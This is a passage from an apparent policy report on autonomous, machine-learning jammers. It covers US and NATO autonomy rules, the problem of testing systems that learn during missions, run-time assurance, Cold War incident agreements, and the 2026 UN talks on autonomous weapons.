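| A supervised system that protects a drone by automatically firing at an uncrewed jammer | Probably not | Exemption for defending uncrewed vehicles against equipment |
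| An unsupervised system that finds any source of jamming and fires at it | Yes | No exemption applies |

The third system matters most for escalation because it lets jamming lead to gunfire without a new human decision. The analyst Zachary Kallenborn told Breaking Defense that this exemption, new in 2023, made it easier to develop an armed robot. The operator need not approve an attack beforehand but must be able to stop it before it does unacceptable damage. At close range, there may be no time to do so.

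A jammer that avoids senior review still has to meet the directive's other requirements if it counts as a weapon system. Officials must record why it is exempt from review. The jammer must finish its work within the time and area its commander intends, or stop and ask for further instructions, and operators need a clear way to switch it off. An officer could approve limits of this kind in advance. However, the directive does not apply to unarmed platforms or to systems that are not weapons. If the Pentagon classed a drone carrying only a jammer as unarmed, the directive would not impose even these requirements.

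CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that the Pentagon should widen the definition to include the software that combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. The wider definition would cover a program that receives an alarm from a jammer and assigns a missile to the source, even if the jammer and the missile were separate machines. It would not cover a jammer that disturbs a nuclear warning radar without firing at anything.

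NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI, which the allies adopted in 2021, cover military AI in general, so they apply to a learning jammer whether or not it is classed as a weapon. Allies are supposed to give each system well-defined uses, test it throughout its life, and be able to disengage or deactivate it if it behaves in unintended ways. The Pentagon adopted very similar principles in 2020. But NATO's text creates no panel that must approve a jammer, and each ally applies the principles through its own rules. NATO has no equivalent of the demanding US procedure, though that procedure probably doesn't cover jammers.

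### Testing a system that keeps changing

Testing relies on the system in the field being the same as the one that passed. A jammer that learns in flight no longer matches the tested version after its first update. If it updates once a second, a two-hour flight produces 7,200 versions, and testing each for an hour would take 300 days.

Even a jammer that never changes needs many trials. If it completes 300 independent trials without transmitting in a forbidden band, testers can be 95 per cent confident that it would transmit there in no more than about 1 per cent of similar cases. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below one in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If the jammer learns, testers cannot simply add up trials of different versions, because the latest may behave differently from the others. An enemy will also look for cases that the trials missed.

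The 2023 directive requires the armed forces to test later changes to a weapon and make sure that critical safety features still work. The Pentagon's test director can require separate tests for each new "operating state". The directive defines an operating state only as values that reflect the system's status, a definition that could cover almost every step a learning system takes. The directive also requires developers to show that they can reprogram AI quickly. These requirements conflict if each round of tests takes months, as RAND found it did for changes to fighters' flight programs.

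Weapons that do go through senior review need new approval if their algorithms, or expected enemy countermeasures, "substantially differ" from what officials approved. A learning weapon could cross that line during a mission, and the directive does not define how much difference is substantial.

The simplest answer is to let the software learn only between missions. Engineers retrain it on the ground, test it and freeze it before take-off, much as Lockheed Martin's engineers retrained and reloaded the F-35's identification model in Nevada. This ensures that the version that flies is the one that was tested, but the software cannot learn during the mission.

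Developers could instead give the jammer a fixed menu of, say, 50 techniques, test each one, and let the jammer learn only which to use. It can then adapt in seconds without inventing a waveform. The order in which it uses the techniques may still surprise people, as the two-channel game showed.

Another approach, run-time assurance, puts a simple program between the learning software and the transmitter. The learning software selects a signal, and the simple program checks its frequency and power, along with the jammer's position and the time. If any of these is outside its limits, the program blocks the signal and substitutes a tested one. Engineers have to prove only that this small program works, because the learning software cannot bypass it. The F-16's automatic ground-collision system uses the same idea with a human pilot, taking over and pulling the aircraft up only when a crash is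 imminent.

Run-time assurance is the best fit for jamming because it works at machine speed and allows learning to continue. But it can check only what the jammer transmits, so it cannot detect whether a permitted signal is disrupting an uncatalogued warning radar. It also relies on accurate data about the jammer's position, which the enemy may be spoofing.

Testers can also examine the learning process rather than any one result. They would let the software learn from scratch in thousands of simulated missions, some against opponents that try to mislead it, and count how often it learns to behave dangerously. Similarly, the US Food and Drug Administration lets manufacturers of AI medical devices set out planned changes in advance, together with the tests each change must pass, so they don't need new permission for every update. The armed forces could use such a plan for updates between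 flights. It would work less well during a flight, when an enemy may be trying to corrupt what the software learns, a problem medical devices do not usually face.

None of these methods gives an opponent much reassurance, because an inspector who examined a jammer's software could not know what it would run the next day.

### What states have already agreed

The United States and the Soviet Union made several agreements about dangerous encounters and interference, and Russia inherited the Soviet obligations. The table lists them alongside the constitution of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency that coordinates the use of radio.

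| Agreement | Operative words | What it means for jamming | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accident measures agreement, 1971 | Each side must report "signs of interference with these systems or with related communications facilities" | Requires a report about missile-warning systems if there is a risk of nuclear war, but does not ban interference | In force |
| Incidents at Sea Agreement, 1972 | Ships must not "simulate attacks by aiming guns, missile launchers, torpedo tubes" | Does not mention jamming | In force |
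| Dangerous military activities agreement, 1989 | Each side must take measures to prevent "interfering with command and control networks" | Applies in peacetime, when forces are close together and people or equipment could come to harm | In force |
| New START, 2010 | Each side undertakes "not to interfere with the national technical means of verification" | Protected the satellites and other sensors used to check nuclear limits | Expired in February 2026 |
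| ITU constitution, 1992 | Stations must operate "in such a manner as not to cause harmful interference" | Bans harmful interference, but largely exempts military radio | In force |

The 1971 agreement deals most directly with the danger that a government will mistake interference for preparation for a nuclear strike. It obliges the two governments to report interference to each other when silence would be most dangerous. But a government that reports interference also reveals that the other side's jamming has worked, which the side doing the jamming usually struggles to find out. Avoiding a nuclear alarm is worth that disclosure in peacetime, but few commanders would want to make it during a conventional war.

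The 1989 agreement goes further by trying to stop the interference itself. Forces that detect it may contact those they believe are responsible. If the other side establishes that its activities are the cause, it must take "expeditious measures to terminate the interference". This procedure suits a slow encounter between two ships or aircraft and could end a disruption that had lasted for minutes, but it would be too slow to stop a one-second exchange.

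A learning jammer makes the procedure harder to follow because its owner may not know what it transmitted. A log would solve much of that problem. A jammer that changes its signal ten times a second makes 432,000 changes in 12 hours, and at 100 bytes an entry, logging them would take about 43 megabytes, less than many phone videos. Officers could check a complaint against the log before answering it. They would not have to show the other side the log, whose contents might reveal valuable techniques.

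The Incidents at Sea Agreement has lasted partly because captains can easily understand its rules, and partly because it has naval officers meet regularly to discuss what went wrong. The agreement has no rule on jamming, but officers could still discuss an incident that involved jamming at these meetings.

China is not a party to any of these agreements with Washington. It has accepted the Code for Unplanned Encounters at Sea, a non-binding 2014 set of rules that advises captains not to aim fire-control radars at ships they meet. The code does not address jamming, so the American and Chinese navies, the two most likely to meet in a crisis over Taiwan, have fewer agreed rules to rely on than American and Russian forces do.

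New START's ban, by contrast, worked because each side needed its own satellites to count the other's missiles, so both gained from leaving each other's satellites alone. A ban on jamming early-warning systems could appeal to the same self-interest, since neither side benefits if the other mistakenly believes it is under nuclear attack. Entanglement makes such a deal difficult, because a radar that gives nuclear warning may also be a useful target in a conventional war.

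The ITU constitution has the broadest ban on harmful interference, but also the broadest exemption for military use. Its members "retain their entire freedom with regard to military radio installations", though these must avoid harmful interference "so far as possible", which leaves each government to judge its own military needs. In 2024, after complaints from France, Sweden and other European countries, the ITU's Radio Regulations Board called on Russia to stop interference with European satellites. Verification was possible, because analysts had traced signals to areas that included Moscow and Kaliningrad, but the board had no means of forcing Russia to comply.

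### An autonomous incidents agreement

Horowitz proposes an agreement, modelled on the Incidents at Sea Agreement, to cover military systems that use machine learning. It would give governments a forum to share information about deploying these systems, and could build on the talks that the United States and China already hold about maritime incidents. The aim is to stop an accident with an AI system from leading to escalation. He calls it a confidence-building measure, a type of arrangement that Cold War rivals developed because both wanted to avoid an unintended war.

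His proposal does not single out jamming, but a jammer that learns would fit the description. Such an agreement could help establish why an incident had happened, the question that caused the most trouble in the Baltic cases. A government might confirm that its forces had been jamming in a certain area and band, but deny that it had meant to affect a warning radar, without revealing the waveform.

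Explaining a jamming incident is harder than explaining a collision at sea. Both navies can see a damaged hull, but only the jammed side knows how badly its radar was affected, and neither side wants to discuss its equipment in detail. A government could also lie about its intentions. The forum would be most useful for real accidents between states that wanted to avoid a fight, and least useful when one side was preparing an attack. Joining would require little of a government that fears falling behind, because no state would have to give up a capability.

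Horowitz also points to the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, a 2023 American initiative that sixty countries have endorsed. It covers military AI in general, including learning jammers. It calls for rigorous testing, the ability to deactivate a system that misbehaves, and monitoring of systems that continue to learn in case critical safety features degrade. It addresses the testing problem more directly than any of the older agreements. But the declaration is not legally binding and has no inspections, and neither Russia nor China endorsed it.

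### The UN talks on autonomous weapons

The main international talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any party can block a decision. A group of government experts spent three years on possible elements of an agreement and adopted its final report on 4 September 2026, according to a United Nations transcript. Campaigners wanted the convention's review conference that November to start treaty negotiations based on this work. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) argued that states had to act because autonomous weapons were already reaching battlefields such as Ukraine.

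Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting formal negotiations, but Russia blocked them, according to Stanciuc's *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), a summary of a *Guardian* report, describes an all-night session that failed to overcome Russia's objections. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the conference ended on 21 November with an agreement to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without a commitment to make it legally binding.

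Activists also blamed the United States, which, like Russia, wants more freedom to develop such weapons. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that people could view it less favourably. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy". The gap is especially wide for jamming, because a system that learned during a mission could change its behaviour thousands of times in a single negotiating session.

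A treaty based on the experts' work would probably not cover a jammer on its own. The experts' provisional draft from December 2025, the *Rolling Text* (CCW GGE on LAWS, 2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as a "functionally integrated combination" of weapons and other components. The combination must be able to "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator intervening in those tasks. The ICRC (2026), the Red Cross body that promotes the laws of war, urged states not to weaken or narrow the description in the experts' later draft report.

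An ordinary jammer selects a target in some sense, but few governments would call radio noise a lethal weapon. If engineers linked the jammer to a missile and let the combined system choose and attack the source of a signal, the December description would fit it well. The description would still apply if people set the target's characteristics beforehand, for example by ordering the system to attack any transmitter of a certain type. The talks could therefore eventually limit systems that move automatically from jamming to force, while leaving states free to let their jammers learn.
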